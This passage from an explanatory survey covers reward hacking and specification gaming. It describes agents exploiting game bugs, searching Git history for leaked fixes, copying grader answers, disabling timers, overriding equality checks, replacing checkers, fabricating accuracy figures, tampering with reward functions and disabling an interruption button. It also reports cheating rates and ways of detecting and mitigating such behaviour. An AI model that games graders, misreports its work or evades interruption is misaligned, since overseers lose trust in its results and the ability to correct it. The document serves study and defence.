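In Road Runner, a video game in which a bird collects birdseed while a coyote chases it, agents learned to die deliberately, although losing a life is usually a setback that designers often expect an agent to avoid without being told. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* that dying at a precise moment makes the agent repeat part of level 1, where it earns more points than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. Earlier researchers had noticed this "Score Exploit".

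The agent benefits from dying partly because it lacks skill. Saunders and colleagues describe the exploit as a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve, although a very different one would do better. A perfect player would presumably go on to level 2, so this case differs from the CoastRunners boat, which scored more by circling than by finishing the race. The designer wrongly expected that losing a life would lower the score at every stage of learning. For an agent that could play only level 1, losing a life was a way to return to the part of the game where it scored well.

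To study whether human oversight could stop an agent from ever taking a forbidden action, the researchers forbade losing a life on level 1. A person watched the agent for the first 4.5 hours and blocked actions that were about to get it killed. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions and take over. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new version of the exploit, in which it ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably failed because this position looked different from its training examples.

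| Oversight in Road Runner | Deaths per frame |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005 |
| First Blocker, after the new exploit | 0.002 |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 |

The repair took 20 minutes of correcting labels in a set of 20,000 frames, followed by retraining. The Blocker's error rate depended on which situations the agent encountered, and these changed during training. A test on the early agent's play would have made the first Blocker look reliable, because the agent had not yet found the situations that the Blocker misjudged.

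A large penalty did not solve the problem either. In a comparison run, the penalty for each death was much larger than anything the agent could gain from an episode, but its death rate still did not appear to fall to zero. In the simpler game Pong, the researchers traced the same problem to forgetting, since the agent had to repeat a forbidden action from time to time to relearn how bad it was.

The arcade game Q\*bert had faults in how it recorded endings. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved agent that lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The agent collected the points for killing the enemy, and the game did not count the agent's own death as a lost life, so the agent could repeat this until the run reached its cap of 100,000 frames. The same evolutionary method also found a way to complete the first level that prevented the game from moving on to the next. The platforms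 blinked while the agent wandered around collecting points, which raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

### Resets that leave the answer behind

A reset can also fail by restoring too much. Many training tasks for coding models use bugs that programmers on real software projects have already fixed. The designer returns the code to a version from before the fix and asks the model to fix the bug. Hidden tests that fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one determine the reward.

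Most of these projects use Git, which stores their history as snapshots called commits. Names such as "main" point to particular commits. Returning a project to an earlier commit moves the name but doesn't delete the later commits, which can include the fix. Git eventually deletes commits that nothing points to, but by default it waits for a grace period, and it keeps any that still appear in its log of where the names used to point. A model that knows the right commands may therefore be able to read the fix.

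In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models look for such leftovers when there are none to find. Nine models attempted 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Each model tried each task three times in a sandbox without internet access, where it could read files but not change them. Gui had removed all later commits, so the results count only attempts to find the answer.

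The attempts fall into three groups. Some models looked for later commits through ordinary Git commands or tried to download the fix. Some searched Git's internal storage for commits that no name pointed to. Others searched the disk outside the project for the hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. Gui did not count it as an attempt when a model remembered a fix from training data or listed the whole history with a routine command.

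The table covers nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. It leaves out a task about a broken build configuration, where inspecting the installed software was a reasonable part of the job.

| Model | Tasks with any attempt (of 9) | Tasks with a search of Git's internal storage |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 5 | 1 |
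| GLM 5.3 | 3 | 1 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |

A task counts if a model made an attempt in any of its three runs, so these figures are not rates per run. The definition of an attempt is also broad. One of GLM 5.3's three tasks counts only because the model listed system directories, which a programmer might do for innocent reasons. Searching Git's internal storage for unnamed commits is harder to explain as ordinary work.

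In its written reasoning on a Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that benchmarks often copy a project at an early commit and that the fix might still be present. It looked for later commits, tried the internet and searched the disk for a second copy of the code. When all of these failed, it wrote its own plan for the repair.

Models seem less likely to search for leaked answers when a task is easy. None did so on two of the easiest tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label. Gui argues that models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. That would explain why they search even in a clean environment, but the experiment did not compare models trained with and without leaks.

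*Maco-RL* supplies part of the missing evidence because it records what happened during training. On one set of software tasks, the models found the code they were supposed to write in leftover build folders, installed packages and duplicate source directories. In an early run, 12.33% of all attempts on these tasks used such leftovers, compared with 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. Since training reinforces rewarded attempts, it would have strengthened the models' tendency to search for them. On other tasks, the models also retrieved fixes from Git history, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often.

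They removed the Git history that exposed fixes, along with build products, installed copies of the target projects and duplicate source directories, all of which could leak answers. They also protected the test files against changes, which addresses tampering with the scoring code.

Later commits left in a repository's history are leakage, not influence, because they are there whatever the agent does. A check for variables the agent can affect would not find them. By contrast, if a reset preserved files the agent had written, one episode could influence the next.

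### Opponents that crash

In competitive games, the reward depends on the opponent's moves as well as the agent's. The agent is supposed to influence those moves, since forcing a bad reply is part of playing well, but the designer assumes that the opponent will be able to reply.

Lehman and colleagues describe a tournament in a 1997 graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares at enormous distances. The network evolved to play an extremely distant move straight away, which won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

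A program that stores every square of a grid extending d squares in each direction from a corner needs memory for d² squares. That is 10,000 squares at a distance of 100 and a trillion at a distance of a million.

In the designer's model of this case, a move influences the position on the board, and the opponent then chooses a reply. In reality, the move also influences the opponent's memory, and through it the result. A perfect player in the designer's model would have no reason to prefer such a distant square.

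Changing how crashes are scored would not fully fix the tournament. If a crash counts as a loss, a player gains by crashing its opponent. If a crash cancels the match, a player that is about to lose gains by causing one, much as an agent in *Maco-RL* would escape the penalty for a failing attempt by breaking the server. Limiting the board to a size that every program can store would stop players from causing crashes by making the board too large.

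### Monsters that stopped firing

An opponent inside a simulator may behave differently from the real one, and an agent trained in the simulator can learn to exploit the difference. In *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the opponents are monsters in a version of the video game Doom, which throw fireballs across a room while the agent tries to dodge. Its reward is the number of time steps it survives, up to a limit of 2,100.

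The agent trained in a learned simulator instead of the real game. To build the simulator, the researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a neural network on them to predict the next image, in compressed form, and whether the agent would die. They then evolved a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, to survive as long as possible in the simulator.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters in the simulator from firing during some episodes. It could also make fireballs disappear as they began to form. These movements did not work in the real game. The simulator had learned only from random play, so its predictions could be badly wrong in situations that random play rarely reached. The controller also received the simulator's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the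 game engine's memory. This made it easier to find movements that made the simulator predict wrongly.

The designers had assumed that the simulated monsters would attack much as real ones do, wherever the agent moved, but the agent's movements affected whether the monsters attacked. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes, includes the case among examples of systems that broke the intended constraints of their training environments.

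Simulators written by hand can have similar faults. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulator for soft robots that saved computing time by using larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, whose lowest parts sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator corrected this with an upward push, and the creatures used the added energy to vibrate across the floor. The size of the time step was supposed to be a neutral setting, but it depended on the design that evolution was optimising.

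Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulator less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into its predictions. They trained controllers at several temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
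| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play lasts 210 steps on average in the real game, and the best previous entry on a public leaderboard scored 820. A controller trained at the lowest temperature therefore came close to a perfect score in the simulator but did no better than random play in the real game.

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the simulator always predicted the more common outcome. An agent that stood still would also have benefited from this error in the simulator's description of the game, so the gap between simulated and real scores does not measure how much the agent influenced the monsters. A large gap shows that something is wrong, but not whether the agent's actions caused it. Finding that out would require comparing how often the monsters fire under different policies in the same simulator.

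Randomness makes an exploit less reliable, because a movement that stops a fireball once may not stop the next one. It also makes the task harder, and at a temperature of 1.30 the controller learned a more cautious strategy with a lower average score. The designer can't choose the temperature from the simulator's scores, because they fall with each temperature increase in the table, while the real score rises and then falls. Choosing 1.15 required testing in the real game.

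As a second remedy for harder tasks, *World Models* proposes running the trained controller in the real environment, recording what happens, retraining the simulator on the new data and repeating the process. If the controller relies on a movement that stops simulated monsters from firing, the new recordings will show monsters in the real environment firing anyway. The researchers needed only one round for their tasks, so they did not test how well repeated rounds remove such exploits.

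## The grader's code, clock and answers in software tasks

When an agent writes software, another program usually scores the software by running it, comparing its output with a reference answer and sometimes timing the run. If both run on the same computer, the agent's code may be able to access the scoring program. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) how OpenAI's model o3 repeatedly used this access. o3 is now an old model, but the report gives enough detail to identify the assumption behind each exploit.

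### What the designers took as given

In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The scorer worked out the correct answer, ran o3's kernel, compared the two results and recorded the time. o3's code searched the running program for the scorer's answer and returned it. A program can carry on while the graphics processor is still working, so an accurate timer has to wait for the processor to finish. o3's code also switched off this wait, so the kernel appeared to produce the right answer almost instantly.

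The designers had assumed that the kernel could not see the reference answer or affect the clock. Copying the answer is leakage and disabling the wait is influence, so each needs its own fix. Keeping the answer in a separate process would stop the copying, but o3 could still have disabled the wait to make a slow kernel look fast.

A system can also score far higher by influencing the clock than by writing faster code. Suppose the score is the speed-up over a baseline of 10 milliseconds. A correctly timed kernel that takes 5 milliseconds scores 2. If the system makes the clock read 0.01 milliseconds, the score is 1,000, however slow the kernel is.

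On another task, o3 tampered with the equality check. The scorer was written in Python, where an object can define what counts as equal to it. o3 returned an object that defined itself as equal to everything, so the scorer's comparison always came out true. Designers who write equality tests rarely consider that the agent could change what "equal" means.

A third task used problems from programming contests, and its designers assumed the whole solution checker was fixed. o3 replaced the checking function with one that always reported success. It then submitted a trivial program for every problem and recorded perfect accuracy.

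In the assumed causal diagram, the agent's code could affect the score only through the quality and speed of its solution. The true diagram also had arrows from the code to the clock, the comparison and the checker.

### How often o3 did it, and whether it knew

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of machine-learning research tasks, the rate was about 30%, more than 43 times as high. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. METR ran these tests on an early version of o3 but saw similar results with the released version.

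The difference may be because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench tasks, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. But METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and that these tasks used different software to connect the model to its tools. Separating these explanations would require running the same tasks both with the scoring code visible and with it hidden.

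Older agents that exploited their objectives, such as the one trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, often had no way of knowing what their designers wanted, but o3 could often tell. In one case, after o3 had produced a plan to exploit a scorer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did fit. METR also raises the possibility that models treat such tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

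METR tested whether clearer instructions would reduce hacking in a task about making a program run faster. It ran o3 20 times with each instruction and counted how often the first response included a plan to hack. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. Because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 46% to 88%. METR also concedes that o3 could probably tell the scenario was contrived, and might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

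Instructions have had more effect in later experiments. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The models cheated in 33.0% of attempts when the prompt gave no instruction about cheating, and in 8.5% when it listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the stricter prompt, and four cheated more with an instruction than without one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that telling a model not to use a particular exploit lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. They note that a real user would seldom know which exploit to forbid. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) therefore tests prompts against exploits they do not cover as well as ones they do.

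The people who tried METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, though, such as starting their clock late, and METR occasionally saw that.

### How METR found the cases

METR used two detection methods because its two sets of tasks were scored differently. RE-Bench scores can go far above what honest work achieves, so METR looked for runs with implausibly high scores and read them. HCAST scores stop at 1, and many tasks are pass or fail, so a successful hack gets the same score as an honest solution. For HCAST, METR asked another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to read the transcripts and report suspected cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, and people reviewed every flagged run.

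Looking for high scores misses hacks that fail. METR read every run on the three groups of tasks where high scores had revealed hacking, and found far more examples because many attempts had not worked. Looking for high scores would also miss a hack that raises the score by a believable amount.

To check the methods against each other, METR applied both to a set of RE-Bench runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the five known hacks in those runs, the model reading transcripts found four and the search for high scores found three. Both methods found two of the same hacks.

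One can use the overlap to estimate how many cases both methods missed, as biologists do when they estimate an animal population by catching, marking and recatching. If the methods work independently, the estimated total is

(3 × 4) / 2 = 6,

which would leave one hack undetected. With only five known cases the estimate is very rough. It is also probably too low, because a subtle hack would tend to escape both methods. METR itself concludes that its counts may be significant underestimates.

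Later work has more systematically compared ways of detecting hacks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming problems in an environment where agents could easily write the expected answers into their code or edit the tests. The detection methods were a model acting as judge, extra tests hidden from the agent, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was very good at recognising clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Efroni instead plants detectable exploits in the tasks, so that a program can count them without relying on anybody's judgement.

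A difference between the reported score and the true score does not by itself establish tampering. Atinafu and Cohen ran a control agent that changed nothing, and the two scores still differed in 11 of 240 episodes with an unprotected scorer. They record a difference as inconclusive unless separate evidence shows that the agent altered the scorer or read the test data.

Deciding what counts as a hack can be harder than finding one. On one METR task, agents often tried to read contest answers that they wrongly believed were available, and METR counted this as reward hacking. METR left out another task, on which models used forbidden operations, because the models might have forgotten the rule. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a chess test in which a model used a chess program in all 20 games when the instructions asked about its "ability", but in none of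 five games when the instructions defined that term.

### Rates in December 2026

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company Gray Swan published in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with others from the same test that Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

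| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than grader tampering. According to Faisal, a run counts if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The agent did free the space, and it didn't change how the space was measured, so this case is closer to a badly described task than to a false exogeneity assumption.

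Small differences in the table mean little. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, averages 0.8%. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise. A high rate isn't inevitable for a capable model, since some of the strongest models available have the lowest rates.

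Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Cheating can be much more common in other kinds of task. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests, 37.1% of passes involved cheating when models were given no anti-cheating prompt. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had suggested that cheating was rare. The US standards agency NIST had found it in 0.3% of logs, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. These percentages have different denominators and cover different models, so they do not measure a trend, but someone who knew only the earlier figures would have trusted the benchmark too much.

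### What raises and lowers the rate

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers an older generation of models, up to o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, but its experiments help explain why rates vary. The tasks can be solved honestly, and the shortcuts resemble ones found in ordinary test environments. In one task, finding certain records in a 50-megabyte log takes the agent about eight steps. In one run, o3 listed the folder, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied them in two steps.

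Evaluation designers often assume that AI systems can't reach such stored answers. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes a much larger failure of that assumption in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation.

In another of Thaman's tasks, the agent must train a model and report its accuracy. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker and found that it never opened the model file. The agent then submitted an empty file and made up plausible accuracy figures. The checker passed the submission, but a grader outside the agent's sandbox recomputed the results and exposed the fabrication.

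Thaman also made harder versions of each task, with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 steps, up from 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
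| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be statistically significant on their own, but the pattern across all the models is clear. It also follows from the ten-hour example in the first section, where honest work added 1 point an hour and influencing the grader added 0.9, so influencing the grader wasn't worthwhile. If the work becomes harder and adds only 0.5 points an hour, influencing the grader becomes the better option, even though the grader hasn't changed. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones.

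Thaman also linked tasks into chains, in which each step needs the results of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and rose sharply at five. Longer chains offer more chances to cheat, but that alone would produce only a gradual rise. If an agent has a 2% chance of cheating at each step, it cheats at least once in about 8% of four-step chains and 10% of five-step ones. Thaman attributes the sharp rise to the fifth step, which is the first one the agent can't check for itself because the grader uses hidden data. An agent that can't tell whether its honest work will pass has more reason to cheat.

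Protecting the scoring files, making checks stricter, randomising intermediate outputs and reducing file access cut the average exploit rate in Thaman's benchmark from 6.5% to 0.8% across all models and tasks. The success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%, which suggests that most of the exploits had not been necessary for success.

Scoring with a clean copy of the evaluation script stopped tampering in Atinafu and Cohen's benchmark, but it increased the median running time by roughly 25% to 31%. The increase was only about 2% when the agent made no edits. Agents tried to alter the evaluation in about half the episodes, but this doesn't measure how often current agents would. The models tested, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are small and old, and any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, including one that a weak model might make by mistake.

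### Reinforcement learning and exploit rates

Thaman compared two models that DeepSeek built from the same base, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. V3 learned mainly from examples of good responses, while R1-Zero was trained from the base model with reinforcement learning. V3 exploited 0.6% of the tasks and R1-Zero exploited 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four groups of tasks. Their training after the base stage also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap.

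Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first one reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed its specification more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. A model that started at 10% would end at 13.2% with the smallest increase and 27% with the largest. The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reinforcement-trained models.

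The increase averaged 301% in settings that involved coding, compared with 43% elsewhere. A 301% increase would take a rate of 10% to about 40%. Much of these models' reinforcement learning used coding and mathematics problems. The models may have found similar exploits during training, or learned a general style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the training runs.

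Some of this behaviour does not involve influencing a grader. In two of the coding settings, one of the tests expects a wrong answer, and a model games the specification by writing code that passes, leaving the test unchanged. In the third, the model invents a summary of an article missing from its files, exploiting the fact that the scoring program checks only the format. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to satisfy a flawed check, but weaker evidence that it makes them tamper with one.

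Greater ability could account for some of the increase. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that the models without reinforcement learning sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to be able to exploit it. Thaman's figures suggest that ability is only part of the explanation. V3 succeeded on 77.8% of tasks and R1-Zero on 81.2%, a small difference compared with the gap in their exploit rates. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had similar success rates of 88.5% and 87.9%, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%.

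Allowing a model to reason for longer had a smaller effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models, and all of them exploited more with high reasoning than with low, but the error bars overlapped for three. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the rate of exploitation.

One response is to use a monitor during training and penalise any hack it detects. METR warns that this rewards a model for hacking in ways the monitor can't see. The monitor's verdict becomes part of the objective, and the designer now assumes that the agent can't influence that verdict. METR prefers to use the monitor to find a loophole and then close it in the scoring code, so that the agent can no longer use it to influence the score.

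*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for cases where the loophole remains open. When the monitor detects a hack, the model still learns from it, but training changes only a designated set of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers delete that set after training. In their experiments, the deletion also removed hacks the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. They have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

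### Whether training makes the grader a target

The evolved program that deleted its target files had no aims about its grader. A language model could likewise pick up habits that happened to earn reward, such as looking for stored answers, but it could also learn to aim at whatever its grader rewards. If it has only learned habits, closing the loopholes they depend on should mostly stop the behavior. If it aims at the grader's reward, it has a reason to look for a new loophole whenever someone closes an old one.

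Models' written reasoning gives some evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model writes about how it will be graded or rewarded. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient or practical. A model that reads the checker and reasons about what will pass is paying attention to the grader, but this doesn't establish that it would put satisfying the grader above doing what the user wants. Written reasoning also may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

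Ordinary behaviour does not settle the question either, because graders, users and developers usually want the same thing, just as the apricot and the reward signal went together in Arbital's example. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whose preferences a model would follow when they conflicted. They took versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They then trained each version on invented documents to make it believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another.

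Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes o3 as following its grader "more and more" over the run. Comparing these versions gives more direct evidence about training than comparing two finished models, because they all came from the same run. A later version might have learned the invented documents better, but that alone would not explain a shift towards the grader, because the documents described the preferences of both sides.

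The experiment covers only one run of one model, which by late 2026 is well behind the leading ones. Because that run left out safety training, the result does not measure how strongly the released o3, or any current model, favours its grader. The model's beliefs about its grader came from documents the researchers had written, and beliefs that a model forms during its own training might affect it differently.

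The test also gave o3 no opportunity to change the grader. It measured whether the model would do what it believed the grader wanted, which a model could do honestly. A model that would follow its grader's preferences but never edit the scoring code would get the same result as one that would rewrite the code if given the chance. To tell them apart, researchers would need to give the same versions of o3 access to editable scoring code and record how often each version edited it.

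## A reward function the agent can edit or steer

When o3 replaced METR's solution checker, it edited the program that scored it. Developers can try to protect such programs with isolation or encryption, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that these measures will keep out increasingly capable agents. They look instead for agents that would gain nothing by editing their reward function, even if they could. Their test case is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time.

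### Rocks, diamonds and two parameters

The agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its reward depends on what lies in a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. At each step the reward is

R = xD + yK,

where D and K are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area. The parameters x and y are each either 1 or −1. The intended setting is x = 1 and y = −1, but the agent starts with the two the wrong way round, so its reward function favours rocks.

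Each parameter has a square on the board, and the agent flips a parameter's sign by standing on its square. The user is on another square. If the agent goes there, the user sets both parameters to their intended values.

| In the goal area | Starting function (x = −1, y = 1) | Intended function (x = 1, y = −1) | Edited function (x = 1, y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
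| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Neither parameter can exceed 1, so R can never exceed D + K. When both kinds of object are in the goal area, R equals D + K only if both parameters are 1. An agent that maximises total reward therefore sets both to 1 and collects everything. It needs only one edit to do this, either changing x at the start or changing y after visiting the user.

The user assumes the agent will not walk around the user's square or step on the parameters. Everitt and colleagues call such assumptions "intended-RF conditions". These conditions are often unstated, and the user hopes that when they hold, the reward function in use will come to match the intended one. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

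The agent is supposed to influence the reward function by visiting the user, so the designer can't simply require the function to be exogenous. The designer instead assumes that the agent will not use any other route. Avoiding the user also counts as tampering, even though it leaves the parameters unchanged. The rules of movement don't mark two of the squares as a reward function, so somebody has to identify them before anyone can call a move tampering.

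Some real reward functions may be just as exposed. A bug in some versions of Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, so a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

A standard agent adds up the rewards it expects from whichever function will be in force at each future step. An alternative, which Everitt and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to judge the whole plan by the function in force now. They call this current-RF optimisation. If S(t) is the state at step t and θ(t) the reward parameters at that step, the agent planning at step k replaces

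Σ R(S(t); θ(t)) with Σ R(S(t); θ(k)),

where both sums run over the steps after k. Under the starting function a diamond is worth −1, and it stays at −1 in the agent's calculation even if the agent plans to flip x. The direct gain from editing disappears.

Changing the reward function would still have an indirect effect, because it would change what the agent does later. The agent might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then push them out again. Agents can handle this effect in two ways, which lead to opposite results in the gridworld.

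Suppose the agent takes later changes to its reward function into account when it plans. It predicts that after visiting the user it would gather diamonds, which its current function scores at −1 each, instead of rocks, which score 1 each. It therefore avoids both the user and the parameter squares, and gathers rocks. It doesn't inflate its reward, but it also prevents the user from correcting its faulty reward function.

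Suppose the agent plans as though it will always use its current reward function to choose its actions. Visiting the user then doesn't change the value of a plan, so the agent has no reason to avoid the user. It also has no reason to step on the parameters. In the gridworld, this agent meets the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

That success depends partly on the layout. The user stands on the shortest route from the agent's starting square to the rocks, so an agent indifferent to the user reaches the user on its way and receives the correction. If the user stood in a far corner, the same agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks.

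Indifference to later changes can also do harm, as an earlier set of experiments illustrates. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built nine small environments for testing safety problems. In one of them, the agent must pass a square that has a 50% chance of halting it for the rest of the episode. It can first take a longer route to press a button that disables the interruption. An algorithm called A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not. Q-learning values an action on the assumption that the agent will follow it with the best available actions, so the prospect of an interruption doesn't count against the shorter route. (The result also required a small change to how Rainbow recorded interrupted actions.)

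In another environment, the agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but drinking makes its later moves mostly random. Rainbow drank the whisky because its update rule, Q-learning, valued drinking as though the agent could still walk straight to the gold. The same feature of Q-learning led Rainbow to leave the off-switch alone. With a different update rule, Sarsa, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, Rainbow avoided the whisky. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes to the reward function, while some forms of Sarsa may plan around them. Which is preferable depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

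These results apply to idealised agents that plan perfectly. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes a practical learning algorithm built on the same idea. They note that existing defences typically keep the agent close to a policy known to be safe, which can also prevent legitimate improvement.

### Learning what the user intended

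Everitt and colleagues also consider what they call direct learning, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. If the agent knows the user's updates are trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the board also had a source of unreliable updates, the agent would disregard them.

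A small calculation shows why forging the evidence gains nothing. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants rocks or diamonds, and believes that an honest message is right 90% of the time. A message asking for diamonds raises its probability for diamonds to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If the agent wrote the message itself, the message would be a request for diamonds whatever the user wanted. The message is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so the agent's belief stays at 0.5.

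This reasoning relies on the likelihood, which is the probability of each message given what the user wants. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn the likelihood from experience, and the designer has to supply it. One proposal derives it by assuming that the user acts more or less rationally towards the intended goal, but that assumption doesn't hold for data the agent has corrupted. If the likelihood treats a corrupted message as honest, the agent becomes 90% confident in whatever the message asks for. If it treats the real user's messages as no better than chance, the agent stays at 50% and ignores a genuine correction.

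A learned reward function can also be wrong when the agent has not tampered with anything. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports an attempt to learn a reward function from comparisons between pairs of runs, using a version of the tomato-watering task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* described earlier. In that version, the true reward came only from the first visit to each tomato square. After 1,800 comparisons, including many in which the better run visited more tomato squares, the algorithm had learned to reward every entry to a tomato square. The resulting policy stayed on a single one. The learned function fitted comparisons like these but rewarded a policy that the true reward function would not.

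With a counterfactual reward function, nobody has to write a likelihood by hand. The agent uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed safe policy. In the gridworld, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes updates can predict that the safe policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Flipping a parameter doesn't help the agent, because the flip can't change what would have happened under the safe policy.

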